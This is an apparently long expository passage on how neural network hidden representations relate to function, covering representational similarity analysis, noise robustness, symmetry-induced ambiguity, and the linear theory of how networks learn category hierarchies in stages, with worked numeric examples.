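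Representational similarity analysis computes the similarities or distances between all pairs of inputs in each system, then correlates the two resulting tables, without using regression. In the same simulations, correlations involving a task-agnostic network fluctuated unpredictably as that network moved through the manifold, even though its function never changed. Correlations between task-specific networks stayed constant, but a minimum weight-norm network and a minimum representation-norm network with the same function did not match perfectly.

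The comparison is not a reliable test of function even when restricted to task-specific networks. Swapping the two rows of W₂ in network A exchanges the network's outputs but leaves the hidden layer unchanged. The sum of squared weights is still 10, the smallest possible for the new function. The similarity matrix is the same because its formula, XᵀVSVᵀX, does not include U, so it has no information about which output pattern goes with which input pattern. Within the minimum weight-norm region, the same function guarantees the same similarity matrix, but the converse is false.

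These results are also relevant to representational drift, in which the neural activity evoked by a stimulus changes over days or weeks while perception and behaviour appear stable. Neuroscientists have observed drift in several species and brain regions. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on the linear network's hidden layer at one moment and found that the decoder's error rose quickly as the network moved along the solution manifold. The network's outputs stayed correct because its readout weights changed to compensate.

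If we rotate the hidden layer of network A by a quarter turn, the inputs produce (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The similarity matrix stays the same, but the old readout now gives (0, 2) and (−2, 0) instead of (4, 0) and (0, 1). In the linear model, hidden representations can drift without changing the function, so drift is weak evidence that a system's function has changed, and a change in synapses is weak evidence of learning. This does not establish that brains drift for the same reason.

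### Which kinds of robustness fix the similarities

Trained networks often have hidden representations that reflect the structure of their task, possibly because such representations help in some way beyond fitting the training data. Braun and colleagues considered three possible benefits, and only one favoured task-specific solutions.

Requiring a network to generalise well does not determine its hidden representation. Error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, so networks A and B have the same error on any test set. Braun and colleagues proved that, of the solutions to the training problem, the one with the lowest error on a second dataset is a least-squares solution plus an adjustment in directions that the training data never used. This fixes parts of the function but leaves the hidden layer almost as unconstrained as before.

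**Robustness to input noise** fails for much the same reason. If independent noise with variance σ² is added to every input component, the expected loss rises by

½σ²‖W₂W₁‖²

For both example networks this is 8.5σ², or 0.085 when σ = 0.1. Input noise penalises responses to unobserved directions, so it favours least-squares solutions over other general solutions, but least-squares solutions can still be task-agnostic.

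**Robustness to parameter noise** is different because the noise affects each layer separately. Let Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ be the errors added to the two weight matrices. For an input x, the output changes by

W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂W₁x + Ξ₂Ξ₁x

Large readout weights amplify noise in the input weights, and large hidden activities amplify noise in the readout weights. When the noise is independent across weights and suitably scaled in each layer, the average output error it causes depends on the solution only through ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the sum that a minimum representation-norm solution minimizes.

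In the example, adding noise with variance σ² to every weight raises the expected loss by σ²/2 times the sum of squared weights, plus 2σ⁴. At σ = 0.1, the increase is about 0.050 for network A and 0.075 for network B. Network B's skewed hidden layer doesn't affect its outputs when the weights are exact, but canceling the overlap requires larger weights, so the same noise raises the loss more.

Minimizing the sum of squared weights fixes the size of the representation, as an example with a single hidden unit shows. If the unit's input weight is a and its readout weight is 4/a, the sum is a² + 16/a². This is smallest at a = 2, where the two weights are equal, and rises as they become unequal. With full matrices, the same trade-off applies in every direction, and the hidden layer can still only be rotated or reflected.

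Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may share representations because both have been optimised, directly or indirectly, for robustness to parameter noise, possibly through penalties on large weights. They present this as a bias some systems may have, not a general law. Their theorems do not depend on how a network reached its solution.

*A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026) studies how noise during training affects recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back into the hidden layer over time. Noise reduced the range of possible solutions by constraining how the weights aligned and the relative sizes of the read-in and readout weights. The resulting solutions differed from those of noiseless training but were not necessarily better, and too much noise drove the network towards trivial solutions. The analysis covers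 a simple task with one time scale and a single whitened input, so it does not show how strong the effect would be in larger networks.

### Tests in ReLU networks

If the hidden units are ReLUs, changing network A to network B no longer preserves the function. Both networks still give the correct outputs for the two training inputs, because their hidden activities are all nonnegative. But for the new input (1, −1), network A outputs (4, 0) and network B outputs (2, 0). With a ReLU between the layers, a matrix Q applied to the first layer generally doesn't cancel with its inverse in the second.

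ReLU networks still have other ways to change their hidden layers. Braun and colleagues used four of these, which earlier work had identified:

1. **Scaling:** multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.
2. **Nuisance units:** add hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
3. **Duplication:** copy a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.
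4. **Unobserved inputs:** change the input weights in directions that never vary in the training data.

The first three preserve the output for every input. The fourth preserves it only for inputs with no component in the unobserved directions.

A nuisance unit can change the similarity matrix considerably. If we add a unit that computes ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) to network A and give it no outgoing weights, the hidden vectors for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). The cosine between these vectors rises from 0 to 0.63, while the network's output stays the same.

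To test the noise results, Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, from eight random initialisations with small weights. They then applied each of the four changes and measured test error with noise added to the inputs or the weights.

With noise in the inputs, only the networks with altered weights for unobserved inputs did worse than the originals. With noise in the weights, those networks did as well as the originals, while error rose faster in the scaled, nuisance-unit and duplicated networks. It rose less in the duplicated networks than in the other two because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. At almost zero noise, none of the changes increased the test error. All of these results agree with the linear theory.

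The experiment is better evidence about the size of hidden representations than about their geometry. Scaling every unit by the same factor, or copying every unit the same number of times, increases every entry of the similarity matrix by the same proportion and leaves the cosines unchanged. Changing the weights on unobserved inputs doesn't affect the similarities between training inputs. Of the four changes, only nuisance units clearly alter which inputs look similar, and they also add activity that makes the network more sensitive to errors in its readout weights. The tests therefore support the claim that needless activity makes a ReLU network fragile, but they don't show that weight noise would lead it to a unique similarity matrix.

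Braun and colleagues also repeated the elephant demonstration. Starting from a trained network, they used constrained optimisation to reshape the hidden activities for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, while requiring every training image to keep its predicted label. The similarity matrix lost its grouping by digit.

Keeping the labels is a weaker condition than keeping the function, because all ten outputs can change substantially without changing the predicted label, as long as the largest output remains the largest. The elephant network shows how differently two networks can represent images that they classify alike. In a separate test, changes that preserved the function exactly also produced a task-agnostic similarity matrix, which is stronger evidence for the linear result.

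Neither experiment measures the total freedom a ReLU network has. The four changes are part of a set that accounts for all the global minima in certain teacher-student problems, but other solutions may exist outside those problems. Nobody has characterised the full solution manifold of general nonlinear networks, even those with two layers.

### A case where small weights are not enough

In a two-layer linear network, requiring the smallest possible weights leaves only one hidden-layer similarity matrix. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) found that more than one can remain in ReLU networks when the data have a symmetry.

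Their simplest example has four ReLU units and inputs that are points on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to one direction, and the four preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If these directions and the readout weights rotate together by any angle φ, the network still reproduces its input exactly.

The similarity matrix depends on the angle. For the perpendicular inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the inner product of the hidden representations is sin φ cos φ when φ is between 0 and 90 degrees. It is 0 when φ = 0 and 0.5 when φ = 45 degrees, while the inner product of each representation with itself is always 1. The ambiguity comes from the ReLUs, because without them the inner product for any two inputs x and x′ is 2x·x′ at every angle.

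A penalty on the sum of squared weights cannot favour one angle over another, because rotating all the units together leaves that sum unchanged. Gaussian noise in the weights cannot do so either when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, because rotating the inputs, weights and noise together leaves the expected error unchanged. So the theorem that parameter noise fixes the similarity matrix in linear networks does not hold for this ReLU network.

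Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained small ReLU networks to reproduce Gaussian inputs, using stochastic gradient descent with a penalty on large weights. Training did not settle on one hidden representation. The preferred directions kept rotating, and the similarity matrix drifted with them. In earlier models of drift based on internal symmetries, the hidden layer changed while the similarity matrix stayed fixed. Some recordings from the cortex also show changing similarities, and symmetries in the stimuli could explain this without a change in function.

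More hidden units can reduce the problem. When n units are spaced evenly around the circle and n is a multiple of four, the cosine similarity of two perpendicular inputs varies over a range of (2/n)tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four units and about 0.025 for 16. But in one simulation with 15 units, noise from stochastic gradient descent made the units gather into four directions. A penalty on hidden activity had a similar effect by silencing all but four units.

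The ambiguity also appeared with images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 ReLU networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. They compared the networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score based on similarity matrices that is 1 for a perfect match. Among the networks with 15 active units, CKA fell as the difference in orientation between two networks grew (correlation −0.91). The reconstruction error was almost unrelated to orientation (correlation 0.03).

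These networks are interchangeable only for tasks that treat every rotation alike. If upright images have a special meaning in a task, the orientation of the units could matter. The result also concerns small networks and a very regular dataset. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that CKA varied with rotation in three standard vision models, but they offer this as proof that such effects exist and don't claim that they are common or that the models are functionally equivalent.

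### Networks trained separately

So far the differences have come from choosing different points on one solution manifold. Networks trained on separate samples also have different manifolds. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, worked out how similar the hidden layers of two-layer linear networks should be when the networks learn from independent samples of the same noisy linear task.

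The task has one output, and training starts from small weights, so each network ends up with a single useful direction in its hidden layer. The question is how closely the directions that two networks extract from the input agree. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs, and let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the label noise. When α is greater than 1, the correlation between the two directions is

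ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1))

At an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.83 with twice as many examples as inputs, 0.33 with 10% more examples than inputs, and 0 when the numbers are equal. When they are equal, the networks have just enough freedom to fit all the noise in their training sets, and each fits different noise. As the number of examples drops further, the correlation rises somewhat and then falls again.

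Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in ReLU networks with 200 inputs and 20 hidden units. They measured alignment by how well an input's nearest neighbours in one hidden layer predict its neighbours in another. Alignment rose with the SNR and had a minimum where test error peaked. But the minimum came when there were about as many training examples as weights, not as many as inputs as in the linear networks, and alignment did not fall to zero. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, also had an alignment minimum near the peak in test error, and wrong labels reduced their alignment. The linear formula predicts the shape of these curves but not their values.

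Umar and Laio conclude that alignment can improve without generalisation improving. In the linear model with more examples than inputs, strengthening the signal while the noise stays the same improves alignment but leaves the test error unchanged. This is partly because the error is measured in absolute units. As a fraction of the signal, it would fall as alignment rose. The conclusion agrees with Braun and colleagues' result on generalisation, but for a different reason, since Umar and Laio's networks have learned different functions.

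Other work suggests that the training algorithm can lead separate networks to similar representations. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, large models tend towards similar representations even when they have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data, such as images and captions. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, proved an idealised version for deep linear networks placed between fixed invertible matrices. Their proof allows two networks to have different widths and depths and to receive different linear encodings of the same inputs.

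Ziyin and Chuang note that almost all global minima in their model are unaligned, because any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between two layers without changing the function. They approximate stochastic gradient descent by adding a small penalty to the loss, equal to the learning rate times the average squared gradient of single examples. As the learning rate approaches zero, this penalty selects only global minima at which all hidden layers in both networks have the same similarity matrix up to scale.

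In Ziyin and Chuang's model, a penalty on large weights breaks the agreement between networks. The formulas from Braun and colleagues reconcile this with the idea that small weights lead to shared representations. The minimum weight-norm matrix, XᵀVSVᵀX, depends on how the inputs are encoded, so two networks that receive different encodings will generally differ, whereas the minimum representation-norm matrix, ONOᵀ, does not change under an invertible re-encoding. For a plain two-layer network with equal, independent noise in every output, Ziyin and Chuang's condition is the same as the one that defines minimum representation-norm solutions, apart from an overall scale, so both results favour the same similarities.

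The proof describes the minima of an approximate objective and does not show that stochastic gradient descent reaches them. It also requires the remaining errors to be independent of the inputs, and the agreement disappears if the two networks learn from differently transformed targets. Under exact gradient flow, the hidden layers depend on the starting weights. Ziyin and Chuang put the CKA score for real models at around 0.2, far below the score of 1 their theorem predicts for the idealised case.

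### The choice of similarity measure

Whether networks A and B count as different depends on which transformations leave the chosen measure unchanged. Inner products do not change when the hidden layer is rotated, while some other measures do not change under any invertible linear transformation. By those other measures, A and B have the same representation, because multiplying by Q turns one into the other.

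The broader kind of measure fits a family of models that Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* It includes language models and many image classifiers. These models give each input x a vector f(x) and each label y a vector g(y), and use the inner products f(x)·g(y) to assign probabilities. For any two labels,

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

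If the labels are numerous and varied enough, these equations determine f(x) up to an invertible linear transformation. Two models that assign exactly the same probability to every label for every input must therefore have final representations that differ only by such a transformation, however nonlinear their earlier layers are.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can assign almost identical probabilities without having similar representations. They measured the difference between models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives little weight to very unlikely labels, so it can be small when two models agree on the likely label but arrange the unlikely ones differently. In one pair they constructed, lengthening the label vectors reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear correlation between the representations stayed at or below 0.001.

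Two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final representations had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but some clusters of images had changed places between the models, and the correlation measure was only 0.55. This shows that similar accuracy or loss is a poor guide to similar representations. It doesn't show that nearly identical functions often have dissimilar representations, because the KL divergence between these two models was about 1.1, so their functions were not nearly identical. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations and output distributions.

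Representational similarity can guarantee functional similarity if it is defined differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines it as functional similarity on the task of reconstructing the input, so two similar representations must also be similar for any task that can be derived from the input. This is consistent with the results of Braun and colleagues, who compare inner products in the hidden layer with the network's outputs. Networks A and B and the network with swapped outputs all keep enough information to reconstruct the input exactly. Reconstruction measures what a new readout could recover from the hidden layer, but the network's existing readout may compute something else.

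## Learning a category hierarchy one distinction at a time

The solution manifold describes where training can end, but not the order in which a network learns. Psychologists often find that children learn broad distinctions before fine ones. During their first year, infants start to treat related things as similar even when they look quite different. Rogers and McClelland, in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, report that this skill covers only broad categories at first and extends to subtler distinctions later.

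Neural networks that learn facts about plants and animals tend to learn them in the same order. The reason is simple enough to derive in full for a linear network with one hidden layer.

### Simulations with a nonlinear network

Rogers and McClelland based their account on a nonlinear network that the psychologist David Rumelhart designed. The network receives an item, such as "canary", and a relation, such as "can", and has to switch on the right completions, in this case "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Its training set covers eight items (two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish).

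Early in training, the hidden representations of all eight items are nearly the same. Plants separate from animals first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items from each other. Each new distinction appears fairly quickly after a long stretch of little change. Partway through training, the network predicts that pines have leaves, which contradicts its training data. In *Semantic Cognition*, McClelland, Rogers and colleagues describe similar errors in children, who attribute properties to objects that lack them.

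Other nonlinear models learn categories in the same order. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* describes a model with separate components for the cortex and the hippocampus, and its cortical component learned global categories before more specific ones.

These simulations don't show what produces the order. Rumelhart's network has several layers and nonlinear units and was trained on a small handmade dataset, and any of these could be responsible. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived the same progression in a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear units, using a solution from their 2013 paper.

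### Splitting training into modes

The derivation starts from the gradient flow equations for two weight matrices and assumes whitened inputs, so that Σxx is the identity matrix. It also assumes that the starting weights are aligned with the task, which means that they have the form

W₁ = RCVᵀ

W₂ = UDRᵀ

The columns of V and U are the input and output patterns of the modes of Σyx. Because C and D are diagonal and R has orthonormal columns, each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer. Each diagonal entry of C is how strongly a mode's input pattern drives that direction, and the matching entry of D is how strongly the direction drives the mode's output pattern.

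If we substitute these forms into the gradient flow equations, U, V and R cancel, leaving

dC/dt = D(S − DC)

dD/dt = (S − DC)C

where S is the diagonal matrix of singular values. Every matrix here is diagonal, so no mode affects any other. A mode with singular value s and entries c and d obeys

dc/dt = d(s − dc)

dd/dt = c(s − dc)

This is the two-weight example from the start, with a target of s instead of 1. A network with thousands of weights now behaves like a collection of separate two-weight networks.

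The last assumption is that the weights are balanced, so c = d. Let a = dc be the strength with which the network currently expresses the mode. By the product rule,

da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

To solve this equation, consider the ratio a/(s − a), which compares what the network has learned with what remains. Its logarithm grows at a constant rate of 2s, so if a starts at a₀,

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

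This is an S-shaped curve. The mode is half learned when the ratio reaches 1, at

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s)

Strong modes are learned first because the division by 2s matters much more than the singular value inside the logarithm. While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so strong modes are far ahead before weak ones have visibly changed.

A network with a single weight matrix behaves differently. Each of its modes obeys db/dt = s − b, and starting from zero this gives

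b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t))

A stronger mode grows faster but has a larger final value to reach. These two effects cancel exactly, so every mode is half learned at t = ln 2, or about 0.69.

### Four items and seven properties

Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each item has its own input unit, which is 1 for that item and 0 for the others (a one-hot input). All four items grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. The canary also flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Saxe and colleagues used this dataset, up to a constant factor, in their simulations.

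It is convenient here to sum over the items when computing Σxx and Σyx. Using averages would only change the unit of time. Σxx is then the identity matrix, and Σyx is the table of properties, with a 1 wherever an item has a property. It has four modes:

| Mode | Pattern over canary, salmon, oak, rose | Strength | Half-learning time, two weight matrices | Half-learning time, one weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
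| Common | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.65 | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Animal–plant | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.73 | 2.15 | 0.69 |
| Canary–salmon | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| Oak–rose | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 |

The two-matrix times assume that every mode starts at a₀ = 0.001. We can find the strengths by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties and shares two with the salmon and one with each plant. The squared strength of the animal–plant mode is the canary's total overlap with the animals, including itself, minus its overlap with the plants: (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3. The squared strength is 3 − 2 = 1 for the canary–salmon mode and 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 for the common mode.

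The solution also describes the hidden layer. Apart from a rotation, an item's coordinate along each mode is √a times its entry in the mode's pattern, where a is the mode's current strength. If a₂ is the strength of the animal–plant mode and a₃ is the strength of each of the two weakest modes, the distance between the hidden representations of the canary and the salmon is √(2a₃), and the distance between those of the canary and the oak is √(a₂ + a₃).

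| Time | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| End of training | 1.41 | 1.65 |

At time 2, the oak is 2.6 times as far from the canary as the salmon is. By the end of training, the ratio has fallen to about 1.2 because the network has also learned what distinguishes the canary from the salmon.

The stages overlap considerably in this example. A mode takes about 2.2/s units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, whatever its starting value, so the weakest modes begin rising before the animal–plant mode has finished. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus. With a₀ = 10⁻⁶, the half-learning times are 2.79, 4.15 and 6.91, and the transitions look much more like separate stages.

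### Temporary false beliefs

The same solution explains how a network can come to believe something false that no training example supports. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the fractions of the common, animal–plant and canary–salmon modes that the network has learned. Its prediction for whether a salmon flies is

f₁/4 + f₂/4 − f₃/2

With only the common mode, the network predicts 1/4 for every item, because one item in four flies. Learning the animal–plant mode raises the prediction to 1/2 for both animals and lowers it to 0 for both plants. Only the canary–salmon mode can correct the error for the salmon. With a₀ = 0.001, the salmon's prediction peaks at about 0.38 at t = 2.6, when the canary's is 0.53, and then falls back to zero.

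The total error falls throughout because learning that animals differ from plants improves many predictions at once, and these gains outweigh the growing error about the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this error with a child's belief that worms have bones, which the child could not have learned from direct experience. They also prove that a network with one weight matrix and whitened inputs never makes such errors, because each prediction moves steadily from its starting value to the correct one.

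Errors of this kind do not always require depth, though. Suppose the canary and the salmon share an input unit as well as having one each, perhaps because they look alike. In a single-matrix network starting from zero, evidence that the canary flies also strengthens the weight from the shared unit. The prediction that the salmon flies is then

(e^(−t) − e^(−3t))/2

which rises to 0.19 before returning to zero. The proof depends on whitened inputs, so false beliefs are weak evidence that a learner has hidden layers unless we know how similar its inputs are.

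### Generalising a new fact

Suppose the network now learns that the canary has some new property, such as being warm-blooded. Saxe and colleagues model this by adding an output unit and training only its incoming weights, which leaves the network's existing knowledge intact. The network then extends the property to another item j with strength

hᵢ·hⱼ/‖hᵢ‖²

where hᵢ is the hidden representation of the canary and hⱼ that of the other item.

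At t = 1.5, when the network has learned half of the common mode and little else, it extends the property to the salmon with strength 0.95 and to the oak with strength 0.77. These strengths fall to 0.88 and 0.31 at t = 2.5, and to 0.37 and 0.14 by the end of training. Children's generalisations also tend to become more specific with age. In the network, this narrowing follows directly from the changes in the hidden layer.

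### Typical items and coherent categories

People regard a sparrow as a more typical bird than a penguin, and they categorise typical members more quickly. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality for a distinction as the item's entry in the input pattern of the corresponding mode. This definition doesn't require specifying in advance which features matter, because the singular value decomposition determines the item and feature patterns together.

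Suppose a dataset contains a sparrow, which has feathers and flies, and a penguin, which has feathers but doesn't fly. The stronger mode has s = 1.62, with typicalities of 0.85 for the sparrow and 0.53 for the penguin. Its output pattern has weights of 0.85 for feathers and 0.53 for flying. An item's typicality is the sum of the weights of its features, divided by s, which for the sparrow is (0.85 + 0.53)/1.62 = 0.85. Likewise, a feature's weight is the sum of the typicalities of the items that have it, divided by s, so typicality and feature weight depend on each other.

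When the network has learned only this mode, it predicts feathers with strength 1.17 for the sparrow and 0.72 for the penguin, which matches the human advantage for typical items. After it learns the other mode, both predictions are exactly 1, so the output no longer shows the advantage. The theory can therefore explain typicality effects in a well-trained adult only with the extra assumption that people's judgements rely more on the strong mode than on the rest.

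A similar calculation addresses why "dogs" feels like a natural category and "red things that cannot swim" does not. Saxe and colleagues hid a category of K_o items and K_f features in a table of N_o items and N_f features. A feature is present with probability p where the item and the feature both belong to the category, and with a lower probability q everywhere else. The category's coherence is

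C = [(p − q)²/(q(1 − q))] × K_oK_f/√(N_oN_f)

For very large tables, the category begins to appear in one of the network's modes when C exceeds 1. If C is 1 or less, no mode resembles the category, although a wide enough network can still memorise each item's features.

As an example, they consider a category of 40 items and 40 features in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, C is 1.26. They call this category easily learned, but that seems too strong. Their formula gives a cosine of only 0.43 between the learned feature pattern and the true one, so the network detects the category without representing it accurately.

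The modes do not always correspond to intuitive categories either. In one demonstration, Saxe and colleagues gave the canary and the rose a shared feature, such as being brightly coloured. The broad distinctions hardly changed, but one of the two finest modes now contrasted the canary and rose with the salmon and oak, and the other contrasted the canary and oak with the salmon and rose, even though the salmon's features had not changed. This happened because the two finest modes had been equally strong, so any mixture of them described the data equally well, and the extra feature was enough to favour a particular mixture.

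### How the data determine the order

The network learns strong modes first, so it learns broad distinctions first only if they are the strong modes. Saxe and colleagues studied when this happens by generating features on a family tree. Each feature starts as +1 or −1 at the root and has a small chance of changing sign along each branch, so items with a recent common ancestor share more features. They proved that each mode then corresponds to a split in the tree and that splits nearer the root have larger singular values. The time to learn a split grows roughly with the square root of the number of branches at its level. If every branch divides into four, each level takes about twice as long to learn as the one above.

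The separation between stages depends on the data. If each of our four items had ten unique properties instead of one, the strengths would be 4, 3.46, 3.16 and 3.16, and the half-learning times would be 1.04, 1.18, 1.27 and 1.27. The order would be the same, but the stages would nearly coincide.

The network can also learn a finer distinction before a broader one. Suppose some features can be negative, so that the canary and the salmon each have an overlap of 3 with itself, −1 with the other, and 0 with each plant. The squared strength of the canary–salmon mode is now 3 − (−1) = 4, while that of the animal–plant mode is (3 − 1) − 0 = 2. The network therefore learns to tell the canary from the salmon before it separates animals from plants.

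People learn and prefer names at an intermediate level, such as "bird" instead of "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues suggest that intermediate categories may have this advantage when their features are strongly opposed. They also note that naming studies usually involve older children and adults, so the results need not conflict with the order in which infants learn categories. Experiments with artificial categories often find the same advantage even when every item is equally frequent, so word frequency can't be the full explanation. The theory shows what kind of data would produce an intermediate-level advantage, but someone would have to measure whether real categories have that structure.

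Adults don't always favour the intermediate level. *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* reports that people detected animals in briefly flashed photographs faster than they detected birds or dogs. This fits the idea that broad categories are easier to access, but these people already knew all the categories, so their speed is only indirect evidence about how they learned them.

*Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* describes three kinds of nonlinear network trained on more than five million words of speech to children. All three learned complex semantic relationships among 720 test words. This supports the assumption that children's experience, and not only neat artificial datasets, contains usable structure. It doesn't test whether children learn that structure in the order predicted from the modes.

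### Relaxing the assumptions

**Correlated inputs.** The derivation still works for correlated inputs if their main directions of variation coincide with the input patterns of the modes. If δ is the variance of the input along a mode, the equation becomes

da/dt = 2a(s − δa)

The mode now ends at s/δ but still grows at a rate of 2s. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* contrasts this with a single-matrix network, where input correlations change the rate of learning. That rate is δ, so a single-matrix network also learns in stages when its inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

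Here s equals δ times the slope the network must learn, so the network may learn a weak relationship early just because its input varies a lot. With a₀ = 0.001, a slope of 1 on an input with variance 4 is half learned at time 0.86, while a slope of 2 on an input with variance 1 is half learned at time 1.90.

Saxe and colleagues found that the two sets of directions approximately coincide in MNIST. In datasets where they don't, the modes interact and the simple solution no longer applies.

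**Unaligned starting weights.** Random weights are never exactly aligned, so the hidden directions of different modes overlap, and training pushes them apart while it strengthens each mode. Saxe and colleagues simulated this competition between modes with 32 items and 1,000 features generated on a five-level tree. When the weights started small and random, the curves stayed close to the formula, although the competition caused some delay.

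Saxe and colleagues trained a tanh network with 32 hidden units on the same task, and its learning curves resembled the linear solution. To measure the network's modes, they computed the correlation between its outputs and inputs and projected it onto the patterns of the linear task. This was a fairly easy test for the linear theory because the small starting weights kept the network almost linear at first. They expect the linear solution to become inaccurate once the units saturate.

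If every mode in the four-item example starts at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the stages almost disappear. The strong modes are still learned first, but the half-learning times are close together, at 0.61, 0.81 and 1.10. If the two layers also start with unequal strengths, the term c² + d² in the derivation stays large even when a is small, and the initial plateau can vanish. When the difference between c² and d² is large and the same for every mode, the network learns all the modes at nearly the same rate, as it would with a single weight matrix.

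Large random weights also change the final representation. Saxe and colleagues trained four networks with 32 hidden units on the canary dataset, two from very small weights and two from large ones. All four learned the same function. The two that started small had nearly identical similarity matrices, while the other two had different ones. Networks that start with small weights end up with nearly the smallest weights that can solve the task and, as described in the previous section, this condition determines the similarity matrix.

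For such solutions with whitened inputs, the similarity matrix of the outputs is the square of the hidden layer's similarity matrix. In the four-item example, the animal–plant mode is 1.73 times as strong as the canary–salmon mode in the hidden similarities and 3 times as strong in the output similarities. Saxe and colleagues suggest looking for the same relationship between similarities in brain activity and similarities in behaviour. Some existing data show sharper categories in behaviour than in brain activity, but nobody had tested the exact prediction when they wrote.

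**More layers.** With L weight matrices that contribute equally to a mode, its strength u obeys

du/dt = Lu^(2−2/L)(s − u)

The network still learns strong modes first, but the plateaus grow longer. With three matrices and u starting at 0.001, the half-learning times in the four-item example are about 3.5, 5.4 and 9.1. In his thesis summary, *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, Saxe notes that small random weights make training exponentially slower than in a shallow network. A product of many small weights is extremely small, so the plateau is very long.

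Good starting weights avoid most of this delay. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers on MNIST, starting from aligned weights and choosing the best learning rate for each depth. The number of training steps levelled off as depth increased. It also levelled off with random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every input, but kept growing with ordinary random weights.

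### What the model leaves out

Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only a small part of human semantic knowledge. They think several phenomena need nonlinear processing, including causal reasoning, understanding other minds, keeping track of who did what in an event, and the effects of dementia.

Leaving out dementia is significant because the nonlinear simulations treat it as the counterpart of development. McClelland and colleagues describe how patients with semantic dementia, a progressive disease of the anterior temporal lobes, develop less differentiated concepts and make some of the same errors as young children. Adding noise to the hidden representations in Rumelhart's network had a similar effect. The network lost specific properties such as singing before general ones such as growing, and it again predicted that pines have leaves.

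The derivation also treats every item as equally common, although young children hear about dogs far more often than about goats. A larger version of the nonlinear simulation included 21 concepts and presented the dog eight times as often as other land animals. The network produced intermediate-level names first and for a time produced "dog" for other animals, as young children do. When frequencies are unequal, one-hot inputs are no longer whitened, and they generally don't fit the special case of correlated inputs that still has a simple solution.

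Neither the linear nor the nonlinear model explains where its features come from, because researchers chose properties such as "has petals" by hand. Jain, Lake and Gureckis call this a well-known limitation in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, and they extend the nonlinear model to raw pixels. Even a perfect account of how children organise such features would not explain how they learn to recognise a petal.

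The linear model also cannot make the effect of context depend on the item. Rumelhart's network produces different properties for "canary can" and "canary has", but a linear network can only add the effect of the item to the effect of the relation, so switching from "can" to "has" would change its output in exactly the same way for a canary as for a pine. Saxe and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the relation and training the network to produce all of an item's properties at once.

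## Whether nonlinear networks learn the linear part of a task first

The tanh network in the previous section followed the linear solution closely, but it started with small weights and learned a task that a linear network can solve. If nonlinear networks generally began by learning a nearly linear function, linear theory would describe their early training even on tasks that no linear network can solve.

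Researchers have made three different claims along these lines:

- **Linear functions first:** early in training, the network's predictions are close to those of some linear function of the input.
- **Strong modes first:** the network learns patterns sooner the more they contribute to the correlation between inputs and outputs, as in the mode equation.
- **Simple statistics first:** the network starts by using the means and covariances of each class, and only later uses patterns that involve three or more inputs at once.

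These claims are not equivalent. Suppose a single Gaussian input has mean 0 in two equally common classes, but a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The best single cut-off classifies 62% of examples correctly, while the best rule based on distance from zero classifies 74% correctly. The distance rule can be computed from the class means and variances alone, but it isn't linear.

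### How much a linear classifier explains

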